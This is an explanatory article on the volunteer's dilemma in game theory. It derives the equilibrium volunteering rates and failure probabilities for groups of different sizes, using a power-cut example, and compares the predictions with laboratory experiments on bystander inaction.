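# The Volunteer's Dilemma as a Model of Bystander Inaction

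## The situation the game describes

The volunteer's dilemma is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what other people choose. It describes a group in which any one member could benefit everybody by making a sacrifice, but each would rather someone else made it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann published the game in 1985, and researchers in several fields have since used it to explain why people who could help in an emergency, or report a problem, often do nothing.

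A common illustration is a power cut that affects a whole street. The electricity company will send an engineer once any household calls, and further calls won't bring one sooner. But calling is a nuisance, and each household can assume that a neighbour has already done it. If they all assume this, nobody calls and the power stays off. The game theory glossary entry *Volunteer's Dilemma* attributes the example to the writer William Poundstone.

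### Payoffs and equilibrium

The households are the players. Each must choose whether to call without knowing what the others have done. Let U be the value to each household of having the power back, and K the cost of making the call. K is positive but smaller than U, so a household with no neighbours would certainly call. The table gives one household's payoff in each case.

| This household's action | At least one other household calls | No other household calls |
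|---|---|---|
| Calls | U − K | U − K |
| Does not call | U | 0 |

If U is £10 and K is £2, a household that calls ends up with £8 whatever its neighbours do. A household that doesn't call gets the full £10 if a neighbour calls and nothing otherwise. If three households call, each pays £2, and two of those payments are wasted. The cost ratio K/U always lies between 0 and 1, and in this example it is 0.2.

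Economists would call the restored supply a public good, a benefit that reaches everyone in a group whether or not they contributed, and would call a household that enjoys it without ringing a free rider. Many public goods grow with each contribution, but here the first contribution provides the whole benefit. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, illustrate a tension in this with a broken traffic signal on a busy road. One phone call helps every driver, however many there are, so a large group should have an advantage over a small one, but the more drivers pass, the easier it is to leave the call to somebody else. The economist Mancur Olson concluded in 1965 that larger groups fall further short of supplying the collective goods their members want, and Bergstrom and colleagues credit Diekmann with putting the problem into a simple model.

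To predict behaviour, game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium. Osborne (2002), in *An introduction to game theory*, defines it as a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own. If every household on the street calls, any one of them could gain K by not calling, so this is not an equilibrium. Nor is it an equilibrium if nobody calls, because any one household could gain U − K by calling. If exactly one household calls, nobody has a reason to switch, because the caller would drop from U − K to 0 by not calling, and a neighbour who also called would drop from U to U − K. A street of twenty households therefore has twenty equilibria of this kind, one for each possible caller.

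These are equilibria in pure strategies, meaning each player chooses one action with certainty. They are also efficient, since a single call restores the street's power. But nothing in the game determines who calls, and every household prefers the nineteen equilibria in which another household does. A convention can determine the caller. In one example from Osborne's *Introduction to game theory*, witnesses decide whether to report a crime. A norm that the oldest person present makes the call would be stable there, because once everyone expects it, nobody gains by departing from it.

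Strangers who know of no relevant difference between them have no such convention to rely on. For them, a more natural prediction is a mixed strategy, in which a player acts with some probability. In the symmetric equilibrium, every player acts with the same probability, which in this game is always above 0 and below 1. This probability can also represent the share of a population that always rings while the rest never do, so no individual has to choose at random.

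The definition of equilibrium is still demanding because it requires each player to be right about how the others behave. Osborne justifies this by supposing that the players have played often, against changing opponents, and have learned what a typical opponent does. This is plausible for buyers and sellers in a market but less so for people at the scene of an accident, many of whom have never been at one before.

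### The prisoner's dilemma and chicken

The best-known game about a conflict between individual and common interest is the prisoner's dilemma, and the power cut can look like a version of it with many players. In Osborne's telling, two suspects sit in separate cells. If both keep quiet, each serves one year. If only one informs on the other, the informer goes free and the other serves four years. If both inform, each serves three. Informing saves a suspect one year whatever the other does, which makes it a dominant strategy, the term for an action that is best regardless of what the other players do. But when both inform, each serves three years instead of the one they would have served if both had kept quiet. Archetti writes in *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* that the term "social dilemma" usually refers to games of this sort.

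A household in the power cut has no dominant strategy. Staying off the phone is better by K if a neighbour is going to call, and calling is better by U − K if no neighbour is. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) gives this as the difference between its game and other social traps. In the prisoner's dilemma, a suspect who informs would do the same again even if he knew the other's choice. But a household that did not call, and then found out that nobody else had, would wish it had called, on purely selfish grounds. It stayed off the phone because of a guess about the neighbours, and better information about them could have changed its decision.

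With only two households, the game is very nearly chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. A Stanford University page on the game gives each driver 0 for a crash. If one driver swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3; if both swerve, each gets 2. When U is 3 and K is 2, two households deciding whether to call face the same payoffs in all but one case. If neither calls, both get 0, and if only one calls, the caller gets 1 and the neighbour gets 3. The difference arises when both call. Each caller then gets 1 because each loses the full K, whereas two drivers who swerve together get 2 each because neither has lost face to the other. In both games, each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does, and the worst result comes when neither player calls or swerves. The same page describes the volunteer's dilemma as chicken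 with more than two players.

### From social traps to bystanders

Diekmann set out to model traps in which a single volunteer can supply a collective good, the temptation to free ride is stronger than the incentive to volunteer, and everyone loses if everyone free rides. He thought there was a definite answer to what a rational player should do only if the players could talk freely beforehand. He wrote that "diffusion of responsibility" frequently produces the outcome in which everyone loses, taking the phrase from the psychologists Darley and Latané. Their 1968 paper *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* reported that people who overheard a seizure were slower to report it when they believed others could hear it too. Psychologists had turned to the subject after the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, when the press described dozens of witnesses who did nothing. Later investigations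 found no basis for that account.

A later paper, *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann, 1993), lists bystanders as one of several applications of the game, alongside firms deciding whether to enter a market, voters, groups in which somebody has to punish a norm violation, and the "vigilance games" of biology.

The bystander effect is the finding that a person is less likely to help when others could also help. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger et al., 2011) describes many studies that show it. However, *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* cites a meta-analysis in which the effect was weaker when the situation seemed dangerous and when the perpetrator was present.

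The game explains bystander inaction as strategic waiting. People who are willing to act hold back in the hope that someone else will go to the trouble. Psychologists offer other explanations. Diffusion of responsibility means feeling less obliged to act because others are present. Pluralistic ignorance means taking other people's inaction as a sign that nothing is wrong. On the dark street, for example, a household that sees no one else reacting may conclude that the company planned the power cut. Evaluation apprehension is the fear of looking foolish if the emergency turns out not to be one.

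The term "diffusion of responsibility" can be confusing because some economists and sociologists use it for strategic waiting, as Campos-Mercade (2020) points out in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*. Diekmann (1993) can add to the confusion, since he writes that the symmetric equilibrium corresponds very well to Darley and Latané's "diffusion of responsibility" effect. The two patterns of behaviour can match without having the same cause.

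Strategic waiting and the psychological explanations differ in what happens to U and K as the group grows. Osborne observes that in the psychological explanations, a larger group raises the expected cost of stepping in or lowers the expected benefit. A person who feels less responsible suffers less from doing nothing, and a person with a larger audience has more embarrassment to fear. With strategic waiting, each player can value the outcome as much in a crowd as in a pair, face the same cost, and still act less often because there are more people to leave it to. Osborne counts this in the game's favour, since it explains the behaviour with the same principles that economists apply to auctions and elections. That is a fair argument for taking the model seriously, but it is not evidence that bystanders reason this way, and all of these mechanisms may be present at once in a real crowd.

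The dark street also differs from the case of a stranger in trouble. The household that calls gets its own lights back, but a passer-by who calls an ambulance gains nothing material, so U has to come from something else. According to Campos-Mercade, the model then assumes that bystanders care about the victim's welfare, and that they recognise the same concern in one another and respond to it strategically. He calls both assumptions strong. Someone who helps because it feels good, or to follow a norm, has different payoffs. They may get little satisfaction from seeing somebody else help, and so have less reason to wait.

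### One person's choice and the group's result

The bystander effect is about what one person does, but an injured person cares whether anybody at all will help. The volunteering rate is the probability that a given player acts, and the failure probability is the probability that nobody in the group does. A larger group may have a lower volunteering rate and still have a lower failure probability, because it contains more people who might help.

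Suppose that two households each call the electricity company with probability 50%, independently of each other. The chance that neither calls is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If five households each call with probability 30%, the chance that none calls is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The larger group is therefore more likely to get an engineer, even though each household is less likely to call. If each of the five calls with probability 20% instead, the chance that none calls is about 33%, and the larger group is less likely to get an engineer than the pair.

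| Households | Volunteering rate | Failure probability | Chance that at least one calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 30% | 17% | 83% |
| 5 | 20% | 33% | 67% |

The street of five is as likely as the pair to get help to someone if each person's volunteering rate is about 24%, and more likely if the rate is higher. So evidence that individuals help less in larger groups is not enough to tell whether those groups are worse at getting help to someone, because that depends on how steeply the volunteering rate falls as groups grow.

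In the symmetric equilibrium, each person's probability of volunteering always falls so steeply as the group grows that the chance of anyone volunteering falls too. Osborne (2017), in the lecture slides *ECO316*, infers that a broken streetlight should be less likely to get reported outside an apartment block than in an area of low-density housing. Few people would be surprised that each resident of the block is less likely to call. It is a much stronger claim that the whole block is less likely to produce even one call, and the evidence for it is much weaker. According to Ginzburg (2025), in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks*, experiments generally find that individuals volunteer less often in larger groups, but they typically do not find that larger groups are more likely to have no volunteer.

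## Why the predicted chance that anyone acts falls in larger groups

The prediction that larger groups fail more often comes from a calculation about one household's choice. Suppose that n ≥ 2 households share the power cut and each decides independently whether to call the electricity company. Let q be the probability that each household holds back in the symmetric equilibrium, so the volunteering rate is 1 − q.

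### Deriving the equilibrium

Calling earns a household U − K for certain. Holding back earns it U unless all the other n − 1 households hold back too, which has probability q^(n − 1), so holding back is worth, on average,

U × (1 − q^(n − 1))

In the symmetric equilibrium, calling and holding back must be worth the same. Otherwise every household would choose the better of the two, and neither everyone calling nor nobody calling is an equilibrium. So

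U − K = U × (1 − q^(n − 1))

which simplifies to

q^(n − 1) = K/U

The left-hand side is the chance that all the others hold back. A household's call changes the outcome only in that case, and economists then describe the household as pivotal. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, apply the same condition to a wider family of games, in which players are willing to randomise only if their chance of being pivotal equals the cost ratio. Suppose the power is worth £10 to each household and a call costs £2.50, a cost ratio of 0.25. A household should call if it thinks the chance that nobody else will call is above one in four, and should not call if it thinks the chance is lower.

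As q goes from 0 to 1, q^(n − 1) also rises from 0 to 1, so exactly one value of q satisfies the condition. Taking the root gives the three quantities of interest:

- probability of holding back: q = (K/U)^(1/(n − 1))
- volunteering rate: 1 − (K/U)^(1/(n − 1))
- failure probability: q^n = (K/U)^(n/(n − 1))

With three households and a cost ratio of 0.25, the probability that both of the others hold back must be 0.25, so each holds back with probability 0.5. A household that calls gets £7.50, while one that holds back has a 75% chance of £10, also worth £7.50 on average. The probability that all three hold back is 0.5³, or 12.5%.

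### Why failure rises towards the cost ratio

The table gives the equilibrium for streets of different sizes when the cost ratio is 0.25.

| Households | Volunteering rate | Failure probability | Average number of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 1.45 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 1.42 |
| Limit as n grows | 0 | 0.25 | 1.39 |

Each household is willing to randomise only if the chance that all its neighbours hold back equals K/U, whatever the size of the street. The street fails when the neighbours all hold back and the household does too, which it does with probability q. The failure probability is therefore q × K/U. Because q is higher in a larger street, the failure probability is also higher, though it never quite reaches K/U.

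The model predicts that each household calls less often when there are more households on the street. If they all kept calling at the same rate, adding households would make a call more likely. Suppose a street of three grows to six and every household still calls with probability 0.5. The chance that none of a household's five neighbours calls is then 1 in 32, so calling would bring that household an average gain of about 31p at a cost of £2.50. Households would do better to call less often, until the probability that each one calls has dropped to 0.24. Each household then faces the same one in four chance that nobody else will call as it did on the street of three.

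The limit follows from the average number of calls. As the street grows, each household's chance of calling shrinks almost in proportion to 1/n, and the average number of calls approaches ln(U/K), the natural logarithm of the benefit divided by the cost. Here that is ln 4, or about 1.39. When many people each act with a tiny probability, the number who act follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of zero is e raised to minus the average. If the average is ln(U/K), that chance is K/U. A street of a thousand households therefore averages about 1.4 calls per power cut, but about a quarter of its power cuts go unreported.

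Power cuts can often go unreported even when the average number of calls is above one, because some cuts get several calls and others get none. The first two rows of the table both average 1.5 calls. Two households that each call with probability 0.75 will both call more than half the time and will rarely both stay silent. With three households at 0.5, the number of calls varies more, and the chance of no calls doubles.

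If calling is cheap enough, larger groups make more calls on average but are also more likely to have nobody call. At a cost of 50p, the average number of calls rises from 1.9 in a pair towards 3.0 in a very large street, and the chance that nobody calls rises from 0.25% towards 5%. Among large groups, both figures rise with group size when the cost ratio is below about 0.135. Nöldeke and Peña prove a similar result for games that need several volunteers.

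The size of the effect also depends on the cost ratio, K/U. A lone household always calls. A pair fails with probability (K/U)², and the failure probability for larger groups never exceeds K/U. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, set the cost of volunteering at 80% of the benefit for some groups. At that cost, the equilibrium failure probability is 64% for a pair, 72% for a group of three and just under 80% for a group of a hundred. Most of the increase comes from adding a second person. When the cost is low, a pair almost always succeeds, but going from a pair to a crowd raises the failure probability by a larger factor.

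### What each player earns

In equilibrium, each household is indifferent between calling and holding back, so its average payoff equals the payoff from calling, U − K. In the example, this is £7.50 however many neighbours the household has. In a pair, each household calls 75% of the time and power is restored 94% of the time. In a street of twelve, these figures fall to 12% and 78%. Compared with a household in a pair, one in the larger street loses £1.58 on average because power is restored less often, and saves the same amount by calling less often.

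Diekmann pointed out these low payoffs in 1985. A household expects to gain no more from equilibrium play than from the maximin strategy, the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that strategy is to call with certainty, which guarantees U − K, whereas a household that doesn't call risks getting nothing.

A household with no neighbours also earns U − K, so having neighbours does not raise a household's payoff in equilibrium. Yet one call is enough for everyone, so if exactly one household called, a street of n would earn nU − K in total, compared with n(U − K) in the symmetric equilibrium. For twelve households, that is £117.50 rather than £90. The symmetric equilibrium therefore loses all the economies of scale that Bergstrom and colleagues saw in the broken traffic signal.

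Olson's thesis about large groups therefore holds only in part here. Nöldeke and Peña quote two versions of it: a larger group is less likely to obtain even a minimal amount of a collective good, and it does less to further its common interests. The first version holds in the symmetric equilibrium, but the second does not, because each member's payoff stays the same as the group grows. In the games that Nöldeke and Peña analyse, where the good requires more than one contributor, payoffs also fall as the group grows.

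Larger crowds fail to help more often. Each bystander is compensated for this by being less likely to bear the burden of helping, but the injured person gets no such benefit.

### The common rule that would serve the group best

The households in a large street could do much better without settling who calls. Suppose they all adopted one volunteering rate, chosen to make the average payoff as high as possible. That payoff is

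U × (1 − q^n) − K × (1 − q)

where the first term is the value of the chance of getting power and the second is the average spending on calls. It is highest where its derivative with respect to q is zero:

q^(n − 1) = K/(nU)

Each household then holds back with probability (K/(nU))^(1/(n − 1)). This differs from the equilibrium condition only in that nU replaces U. If a household makes the only call, the call is worth U to that household and nU to the whole street. A self-interested household weighs the cost of calling against U, while someone designing a rule for the group would weigh it against nU.

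The next table compares the two rules, again with a cost ratio of 0.25.

| Households | Volunteering rate, equilibrium | Volunteering rate, best common rule | Failure, equilibrium | Failure, best common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 22.0% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 24.7% | 0.2% |

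Under the best common rule, the chance that nobody calls rises slightly from two households to three, then falls towards zero as the street grows. The average number of calls rises from 1.75 in a pair to 3.6 in a street of twelve and 5.9 in a street of a hundred. Most of those calls are redundant, but they guard against nobody calling, and their average cost per household is small when the street is large. Each household's average payoff is £9.11 in the street of twelve and £9.83 in the street of a hundred, compared with £7.50 in equilibrium.

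In both columns, the street is the same size and the households act independently, with no way to choose a caller. So neither size nor lack of coordination is enough to make the chance that nobody calls keep rising. It rises in equilibrium because households free ride, each ignoring what its call would be worth to the others.

The individual volunteering rate falls with group size under both rules, though. Even households that cared only about their common interest would want each household to call less often as more joined the street. A lower individual rate in larger groups is therefore weak evidence of selfishness. Detecting free riding requires comparing the actual fall in the rate with the fall that would best serve the common interest.

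Krueger, Ullrich and Chen (2016), in *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, give a two-player example with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1. The equilibrium volunteering rate is 0.5, but a rate of 0.75 maximizes the players' combined payoff. The higher rate, which they describe as that of a player who weighs both players' outcomes equally, cuts the chance that neither volunteers from 25% to about 6%. Some risk remains even then, because neither player knows what the other will do.

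### Superrationality

In 1985, Diekmann suggested calling the best common rule "superrational", a term he took from the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter. In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), Hofstadter used the idea in essays on cooperation and the danger of nuclear war. A superrational player assumes that equally rational players facing the same problem will reach the same answer, and so asks which answer would be best if everyone reached it. *Asymmetric interaction paired with a super-rational strategy*, by He, Wang and colleagues, treats this as the game-theory counterpart of Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that one should act only on rules one could want everyone to follow.

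Other writers have reached the same idea in different ways. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) gives a single mathematical definition for superrationality, Kantian optimisation, and team reasoning, in which people ask what "we" should do. Bergstrom (2017), in *Efficient Ethical Rules for Volunteer's Dilemmas*, uses the name "symmetric ethical optimum".

In the volunteer's dilemma, the best rule for all players to share is to call with a certain probability. If they could choose only between everyone calling and nobody calling, everyone calling would be better, but it would earn each player only U − K, the same as the equilibrium. Raub (2022), in *Conceptualizing 'Cooperation' and 'Defection' in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, objects to the common practice of labelling the choice to volunteer "cooperation", because the group wastes n − 1 contributions when everybody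 volunteers. Raub would reserve the label for players who use the superrational probability.

Diekmann concluded that superrationality "might be a way out of the trap" but is not an equilibrium. In the street of twelve, suppose that eleven households follow the best common rule and call with probability 0.30. The chance that all eleven hold back is only about 2%, so the twelfth would gain an average of 21p by calling, at a cost of £2.50. If it never calls, it earns £9.79 on average, compared with £9.11 from following the rule. In general, a lone defector earns an average of U − K/n. Every household has the same incentive to defect, and if they all do, nobody calls.

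A defender of superrationality would reply that no household can defect alone, because if the twelve reason alike and one decides not to call, they all will. This has some force when players know they think alike, but a household would have to treat its own decision as a guide to what its neighbours will do. Nash equilibrium takes the neighbours' behaviour as given, and one household's change of mind does not change its neighbours' minds. Krueger and colleagues point out that a superrational player must also expect the other player to be superrational.

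They also explain why expecting others to match one's own choice helps less here than in the prisoner's dilemma. There, a player who expects to be matched has a reason to cooperate, since mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. In a two-player volunteer's dilemma, the best results come when the players choose differently. A player who expects to be matched therefore expects a wasted call if they call and no help if they don't.

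Neighbours would also find the rule hard to enforce. Raub notes that they can observe whether a household called, but not the probability it used to decide. A household that never intended to call looks the same as one that followed the rule and happened not to call.

### Equilibria with a single volunteer

The n equilibria in which one known household calls do not have this enforcement problem, because that household would lose by backing out. *Quantum Volunteer's Dilemma* (Koh, Kumar and Goh, 2024) proves that these are the only equilibria without randomisation in a version where volunteers split the cost, and the same reasoning applies here.

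In all n of these equilibria the power is certain to come back, however large the street. The caller earns U − K, the same as in the symmetric equilibrium, and every other household earns U instead of U − K. Moving from the symmetric equilibrium to any of these would therefore harm nobody and benefit n − 1 households. As Raub observes, the difficulty is bargaining over who calls. A fair lottery to pick the caller would give each household U − K/n on average, or £9.79 in the street of twelve. But the households would have to organise the lottery jointly, and they have no way to do so in this game.

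Kopányi-Peuker also mentions equilibria between these extremes, in which some players never volunteer and the rest randomise. If ten of the twelve households are known never to call, the other two can behave as a pair, each calling with probability 0.75. The ten have no reason to change, because the chance that both of the others hold back is only 6%, well below the cost ratio. Nobody calls 6% of the time, as on a street of two households, instead of 22%. The chance that nobody acts therefore depends on how many people think the job might be theirs. If everybody in a crowd of a hundred looks to the two people nearest the victim, the model predicts the same chance of inaction as for a pair.

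### Which equilibrium to expect

The prediction that failure rises with group size thus comes from one equilibrium among many, so it depends on having a reason to expect that one. The usual argument assumes that the players are identical, that they cannot communicate, and that no convention assigns the job to any of them. There is then no reason to expect the seventh household to call rather than the eighth. Diekmann put this more formally in 1993, noting that some theories of equilibrium selection, including that of the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, require a solution to stay the same if the players are renumbered. In the symmetric game, this requirement rules out every equilibrium with a single volunteer.

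Real people are never identical, so one can object to a model that treats them as if they were. In the same paper, Diekmann discusses the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a "prominent" solution, one that stands out enough for people to converge on it without speaking. If everyone knows that one household can call more easily, that household is the obvious candidate. The objection is strong when the difference is visible, but much weaker when it is private. If calling is slightly harder for a household on a busy evening, and only that household knows how busy it is, its neighbours still cannot tell who is best placed to call. The important premise is that the players have no difference they can use to choose among themselves.

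The assumption that bystanders cannot communicate suits strangers who hear a scream from separate flats. It is harder to defend for people standing together on a pavement, where one person saying "I'll call for help" may be enough to move the group to an equilibrium with a single volunteer. The speaker then has good reason to keep their word, because the others will no longer be planning to call.

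The assumption that people lack a convention is most plausible when they meet only once. Nöldeke and Peña assume that players cannot identify one another by role, which they describe as the standard justification for symmetric strategies in evolutionary game theory. They acknowledge that this assumption fails when group members interact repeatedly, because players can then base their choices on what happened before. Neighbors who have been through several power cuts, for example, may know who usually calls. People who meet only once have no such history. Diekmann writes that the equilibria with one volunteer are "usually not attainable without coordination". Without it, each player in a large group would have to guess the same name out of many.

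Another objection is that people don't decide whether to help by tossing a coin, and the theory gives them little reason to. If the other households call with the equilibrium probability, a household does equally well on average whether it always calls, never calls or calls with some probability in between. Game theorists call such an equilibrium weak, because a player who departs from it loses nothing. This raises the question of what would keep the probabilities at exactly the equilibrium level.

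One answer treats the probability as the share of a population that volunteers. Archetti (2009) argues that when volunteering is costly, free riders can invade a population of volunteers and settle into a stable mixture with them. When volunteers are more common than in the equilibrium, free riders get higher payoffs and their share grows, and the reverse happens when volunteers are rarer. But this process takes many repetitions, which a one-off emergency does not allow.

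The small private differences in cost offer another answer. A household may call on a quiet evening but not on a busy one. It doesn't choose at random, but its choice looks random to neighbours who don't know its costs. Game theorists call this reinterpretation purification, and Nöldeke and Peña cite a proof that it works for symmetric equilibria in this family of games. Diekmann's answer is more practical. Experimenters cannot see whether subjects randomise, but they can compare the proportion who volunteer with the proportion predicted, so they can find the prediction wrong without knowing how subjects decide.

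This analysis assumes that people will play some equilibrium, which is also open to dispute. Equilibrium play earns no more on average than calling for certain, and it risks getting nothing. Raub points out that Harsanyi's 1977 theory recommends the maximin strategy in games like this. Every household would then call, and no group of any size would fail. But a household that trusts its neighbours to follow this advice can save K by not calling.

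Ginzburg describes both group-size predictions as fairly robust to changes in the game, but Guha, in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, finds that the second one breaks down in large groups when only a fraction of the players follow maximin. Suppose that one household in ten always calls and the rest are strategic, with a cost ratio of 0.25. In a small street, the strategic households call less often to offset those that always call, so the failure probability is the same as in the original equilibrium. It rises to about 22% in a street of fourteen. Beyond that size the strategic households never call, so each extra household only adds to the chance that the street includes one that always calls. The failure probability falls to about 4% with thirty households and 0.5% with fifty.

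## Experimental tests of group size

The model predicts that larger groups have a lower volunteering rate and a higher failure probability. Experimenters can test both predictions in a laboratory by setting U and K in money and telling everyone the group size. The early bystander research was less suited to testing the second prediction. Kopányi-Peuker points out that in Darley and Latané's seizure experiment, each group contained one real subject and the experimenters supplied the rest, so there was no group outcome to record.

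Researchers can measure the failure probability by counting the groups in which nobody volunteers, but this takes many subjects when groups are large. A hundred subjects make fifty pairs but only one group of a hundred. Researchers can instead calculate the probability from the volunteering rate, even when some people are much more willing to volunteer than others, provided that everyone decides separately and the experimenter forms the groups at random.

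### The first experiments

Diekmann tested his own game in 1986. Bergstrom and colleagues report that he used hypothetical money. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, list his test among the studies that mostly found less individual volunteering in larger groups. In 1993, Murnighan, Kim and Metzger gave written scenarios, some with large groups, to students who knew they would earn nothing from their answers. Kopányi-Peuker reports that volunteering changed steadily with group size in only some of the scenarios.

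Axel Franzen tested a much wider range of group sizes in 1995. He gave a questionnaire to 203 people, each of whom made one decision for a group of a stated size between 2 and 101. He assigned them to groups only afterwards. The benefit was 100 and the cost 50, a cost ratio of 0.5. Kopányi-Peuker writes that the subjects were paid after the experiment, but Bergstrom and colleagues describe the money as hypothetical.

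*An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation* (Goeree and Holt, 2005) reprints Franzen's volunteering rates. The table lists them beside the equilibrium rates, with the failure probability each rate implies.

| Group size | Volunteering rate, observed | Volunteering rate, equilibrium | Failure, implied by observed rate | Failure, equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 50% | 12% | 25% |
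| 3 | 58% | 29% | 7% | 35% |
| 5 | 43% | 16% | 6% | 42% |
| 7 | 25% | 11% | 13% | 45% |
| 9 | 35% | 8% | 2% | 46% |
| 21 | 30% | 3% | under 0.1% | 48% |
| 51 | 20% | 1% | under 0.1% | 49% |
| 101 | 35% | 1% | under 0.1% | 50% |

People volunteered less in larger groups, and Goeree and Holt note that the effect of size was statistically significant. But the rate stopped falling at around 20% to 35%, although it was predicted to fall to about 1%. The variation beyond groups of five probably means little, because 203 people across eight sizes is only about 25 per size, which leaves each rate uncertain by around ten percentage points either way. That uncertainty is far too small to explain the failure of the second prediction, that half of all groups of 101 would have no volunteer. At anything like the observed rate, almost every group of that size would have at least one.

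### Twenty rounds with the same payoffs

In *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) had subjects play 20 rounds for real money in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12. Repeated play let them learn how others behave, which people answering a questionnaire once cannot do. Such learning is the usual justification for expecting equilibrium play. In each round, all players chose at the same time. Each earned 1 if anyone in the group volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did, and volunteering cost 0.2. The difference between the two outcomes, U, was 0.8, so the cost ratio was 0.25, as in the power-cut example.

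In the experiment, the volunteering rate fell as groups grew, as the theory predicts, but the share of groups with no volunteer also fell, which contradicts the theory. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe a steady decline from groups of three to groups of twelve.

The reason is that individual rates fell less with group size than the equilibrium predicts. Average rates were lower than predicted in pairs and higher than predicted in groups of six or more, which put them closer to 50% in both cases. In a group of twelve, a modest amount of extra volunteering from each member adds up, so the group does much better than predicted.

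### Quantal response equilibrium

Goeree, Holt and Smith explain this pattern with quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. In this model, players usually choose the better option but sometimes choose the worse one, and they make this mistake less often when it would reduce their payoff more. They also take into account that others make mistakes.

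The usual version has one extra number, the precision λ. As before, let q be the probability that a player holds back. Volunteering then changes a player's average payoff, compared with holding back, by

D = U × q^(n − 1) − K

and the volunteering rate is

1 − q = 1 / (1 + e^(−λD))

When λ is zero, players ignore the payoffs and volunteer half the time. When λ is very large, they almost always choose the option with the higher expected payoff, even if the difference is tiny, so the result approaches the ordinary Nash equilibrium. Since q appears in both equations, a solution is a rate of volunteering that players will match, mistakes included, when they expect others to volunteer at that rate.

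Goeree, Holt and Smith estimated λ at 11.0. *Application: Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer's Dilemma*, a book chapter that reanalyses their data, estimates it at 11.1 and gives fitted volunteering rates for each group size. In a group of twelve, the fitted rate is about 20%. The chance that none of the other eleven volunteers is then about 9%, so volunteering brings an average gain of 0.07 at a cost of 0.20, a net loss of 0.13. With λ at 11, players choose an option with that net loss about 20% of the time, which matches the fitted rate.

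The next table shows the fitted rates and the failure probabilities they imply.

| Group size | Volunteering rate, Nash | Volunteering rate, fitted | Failure, Nash | Failure, implied by fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 6.3% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 18.9% | 10.9% |
| 9 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 21.0% | 8.9% |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 22.0% | 7.2% |

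Errors tend to make pairs worse off and large groups better off. In a pair, volunteering is the better option at the fitted rate, so the typical mistake is not to volunteer. In a group of twelve, the typical mistake is to volunteer, which benefits everyone else. In a group of three, the Nash equilibrium rate of volunteering is 50%, so errors in the two directions cancel out and the precision does not affect the rate.

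Errors also prevent the volunteering rate from falling towards zero. A needless volunteer loses only K, which is 0.2 here, and with λ at 11 people make a mistake of that size about 10% of the time. Each member therefore volunteers at least about 10% of the time, however large the group, and a group of fifty would fail less than 1% of the time. Goeree and Holt prove more generally that, with any amount of error, the failure probability eventually goes to zero as the group grows.

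The quantal response model is fairly restrictive, even with an adjustable error term. Whatever the precision, the predicted rate must lie between the Nash rate and 50%. Goeree, Holt and Smith also fitted a single precision to all five group sizes. Kawagoe, Matsubae and Takizawa (2015), in *Quantal Response Equilibria in a Generalized Volunteer's Dilemma and Step-level Public Goods*, likewise found that the model explained laboratory data better in a family of games, some of which require several volunteers.

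The simple version treats all players as alike, so their individual volunteering rates over 20 rounds should be similar. In the experiment, those rates varied much more than the model allows. Goeree, Holt and Smith therefore tried two versions in which players have different tastes. In one, each person gets some extra satisfaction, or "warm glow", from volunteering. In the other, people dislike volunteering when somebody else has also volunteered. These additions change what "error" means, because a player who enjoys volunteering looks to an observer much like one who often volunteers by mistake, except that the first player keeps doing it.

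### One decision in groups of up to 103

Kopányi-Peuker (2019) tested groups of up to about a hundred people, with 648 subjects in linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia. The subjects had just finished an unrelated experiment on asset prices and did not know another would follow. Each then had two minutes to make a single decision, knowing the exact size of the group. The benefit was €10, and the cost was €5 for some groups and €8 for others.

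The table sets the results beside the equilibrium rate and the best common rule, the shared rate that would serve the group best.

| Group size | Cost | Observed rate | Equilibrium rate | Best common rule | Groups with a volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | €5 | 31% | 29% | 59% | 22 of 33 |
| 15 | €5 | 20% | 5% | 22% | 6 of 6 |
| 39 | €5 | 23% | 2% | 11% | 1 of 1 |
| 103 | €5 | 21% | 1% | 5% | 1 of 1 |
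| 3 | €8 | 20% | 11% | 48% | 13 of 32 |
| 15 | €8 | 11% | 2% | 19% | 6 of 6 |
| 39 | €8 | 23% | 1% | 10% | 1 of 1 |
| 92 | €8 | 18% | under 1% | 5% | 1 of 1 |

Even the first prediction fits these results poorly. When volunteering cost €5, the rate of volunteering dropped from 31% in groups of three to 20% in groups of fifteen, a difference with only weak statistical support, and then stayed roughly level in larger groups. When it cost €8, the rate was higher in the group of 39 than in groups of fifteen. Raising the cost from €5 to €8 reduced volunteering in groups of three but had no significant effect in any larger group.

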